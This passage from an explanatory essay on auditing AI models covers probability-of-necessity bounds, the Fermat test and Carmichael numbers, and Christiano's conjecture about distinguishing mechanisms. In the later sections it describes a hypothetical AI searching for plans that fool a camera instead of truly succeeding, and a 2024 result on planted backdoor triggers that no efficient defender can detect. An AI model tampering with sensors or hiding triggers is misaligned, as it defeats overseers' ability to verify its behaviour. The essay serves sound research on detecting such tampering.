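The Restatement commentary reproduced by Open Casebook warns courts that a scientist may reasonably call a doubtful chemical toxic because the harm if it is toxic would far exceed the benefit of using it. A court that treats this sensible precaution as a finding of fact will overstate the evidence. An auditor should likewise report the probability that a suspected cause produced the output separately from any recommendation about what to do.

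### The probability of necessity

Under the Massachusetts jury instruction, jurors subtract one survival rate from another. If negligence cut a patient's chance of survival from 60% to 40%, the family receives 20% of full damages. But once the patient has died, the probability that negligence caused the death is higher than 20%. Of 100 such patients, 60 die after negligent care and 40 would have died after good care. If negligence never saves a patient who would have died after good care, it caused 20 of the 60 deaths, or one in three.

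Judea Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity. It is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur:

PN = P(*Y* would not have occurred without *X* | *X* and *Y* both occurred)

This is the but-for test with a probability attached. Data about groups usually can't determine it, because nobody can observe the same patient with both good and bad care. Let *r*₁ be how often the effect occurs with the cause and *r*₀ how often it occurs without, in groups that are otherwise alike. Then

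max(0, (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *r*₀) / *r*₁)

In the earlier example of a toxic substance, 25 in every 10,000 exposed people fell ill, against 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people. The formula puts PN between 60% and 100%. PN is exactly 60%, the familiar figure, if the exposure never protects anyone. But in principle the exposure could have caused all 25 illnesses and saved the ten people who would otherwise have fallen ill, which would make PN 100%. Doubling the risk therefore guarantees a PN of at least 50%, but a smaller increase does not prove that PN is below 50%. Even these limits can be wrong if the groups differ in some other way, such as age.

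We can apply the same formula to an experiment described earlier. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model added a reminder to call 9-1-1 in 42% of runs, and in 6% once they suppressed certain features. If those rates are accurate, the probability that the features were necessary for any given reminder is at least 86%. That would satisfy a civil court, although each rate comes from only 50 runs.

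Access to the network can provide an answer instead of a range. In the loan network, suppose that half of applicants have good records and that an auditor adds the code phrase to a random selection of applications. The network approves all applications with the phrase and half of those without it. Both limits on PN are then 50%, so from the approval rates alone, the phrase is as likely as not to have been necessary for a particular approval. Rerunning that application without the phrase shows whether the phrase was necessary. PN is 1 in Case 2, where the applicant's record is bad, and 0 in Case 3, where it is good.

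For a language model, the investigator also needs the random seed. In the earlier example, removing a component lowered the probability of "approve" from 0.60 to 0.58. From those two numbers alone, the investigator can place PN between 3% and 70%. Knowing how the sampler uses its random numbers narrows this to 3%. With the seed as well, the investigator can determine whether removing the component would have changed the output.

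However, a PN of 0 does not rule out the phrase as a cause. The phrase was one of two causes in Case 3 and the only cause in Case 4, yet in both cases the network would have approved the loan without it. Better data can't fix this, because PN measures only necessity.

### A test that some composite numbers pass

So far, more access to the network has reduced doubt about the cause. But Christiano has worried that two mechanisms might be different and yet impossible to tell apart in a reasonable time, even with every weight available. The closest example is the quick test for primes mentioned earlier.

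This is Fermat's primality test. For some chosen number *a*, it checks whether *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, as they always do when *n* is prime. With *a* = 2:

| *n* | Remainder of 2ⁿ divided by *n* | Fermat test | Prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | pass | yes |
| 15 | 8 | fail | no |
| 561 | 2 | pass | no |

Most composite numbers fail for some choice of *a*, and trying a second *a* catches many that passed with the first. But a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

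To see why, we need Fermat's theorem that if a prime *p* does not divide *a*, then *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the three prime factors of 561, the relevant powers are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them happen to divide 560:

- Dividing by 3, *a*² leaves 1, so *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*²)²⁸⁰ also leaves 1.
- Dividing by 11, *a*¹⁰ leaves 1, so *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*¹⁰)⁵⁶ also leaves 1.
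- Dividing by 17, *a*¹⁶ leaves 1, so *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*¹⁶)³⁵ also leaves 1.

Multiplying by *a* once more shows that *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17. (If one of these primes divides *a*, both remainders are zero for that prime.) The difference between *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* is therefore a multiple of all three primes, and so of 561. This means 561 passes the test because of a coincidence among its factors, rather than because it has no smaller factors, as a prime does.

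Suppose a network has learned to identify primes only by Fermat's test, and someone uses it to search for a large prime with some further property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Christiano fears that an AI could similarly search through plans until it found one that would look good on camera, even though nothing inside the AI distinguished a safe diamond from a faked picture of one.

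### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

Christiano conjectures that some efficient procedure can always tell clearly distinct mechanisms apart. A stronger version of the conjecture adds that writing down the procedure takes no more information than writing down the original computation.

Primality supports the conjecture, because better tests exist. One of them looks at the intermediate steps of Fermat's calculation. For 561, the final result is the same as a prime's, but an intermediate step shows that 561 isn't prime. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. So 67² − 1, which equals 66 × 68, must be a multiple of 561. A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, and 561 divides neither 66 nor 68, so it can't be prime.

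Another of Christiano's examples concerns the determinant of a matrix, a number we get by adding and subtracting many products of its entries. The determinant can be zero because every product contains a zero, or because nonzero products happen to cancel. To find out which, we can replace all the nonzero entries with new random numbers. The determinant will almost certainly stop being zero if the products had cancelled, and will stay at zero if every product contains a zero.

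In 2022 Christiano gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering. The conjecture covers every possible computation, and few claims that broad turn out to be true. The lack of a known counterexample is weak evidence for it, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanism" well enough to recognise one. People also knew Fermat's primality test long before they found fast, reliable tests in the 1970s, so training might produce a mechanism without producing a way to distinguish it from mechanisms that imitate it.

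One commenter replied that Christiano was conflating whether a distinguishing procedure exists with whether there is a general method for finding it. For primes the procedure exists, but mathematicians found it by studying numbers, and nobody knows a method that would automatically turn Fermat's test into a better one. An auditor needs such a method, because knowing that a suitable detector exists among all possible programs is of little use without a way to find it.

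Another commenter thought that the network in the example lacked knowledge, and that more training data would fix this if it had never seen a Carmichael number. Christiano answered that everything the network predicts is correct. It correctly predicts that 561 will pass the test, which is why a search can exploit it. The two agreed that a model of the real world with this flaw would be very strange. A model that can predict what a camera will show presumably keeps track of the objects in front of the camera, whereas being prime has little internal structure to represent.

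If the conjecture is false, developers would have to rely on some other feature of tampering. Christiano suggested making sensors so hard to fool that only a system trying to fool them would succeed, and then looking for signs that a system is trying.

A later result bears on the commenter's distinction. In 2024 Christiano, Xu and two colleagues analysed a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen trigger. A defender receives the altered function and a single input, and must say whether that input is the trigger. The researchers proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can succeed against every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. A quick test exists, which is to compare the input with the trigger, but the defender can't find that test in time. They also proved that an efficient defence is possible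 for some simpler functions, such as small decision trees. Trained networks are far more complicated than small decision trees, but most have not been cryptographically scrambled, so these results don't establish how hard they are to defend.
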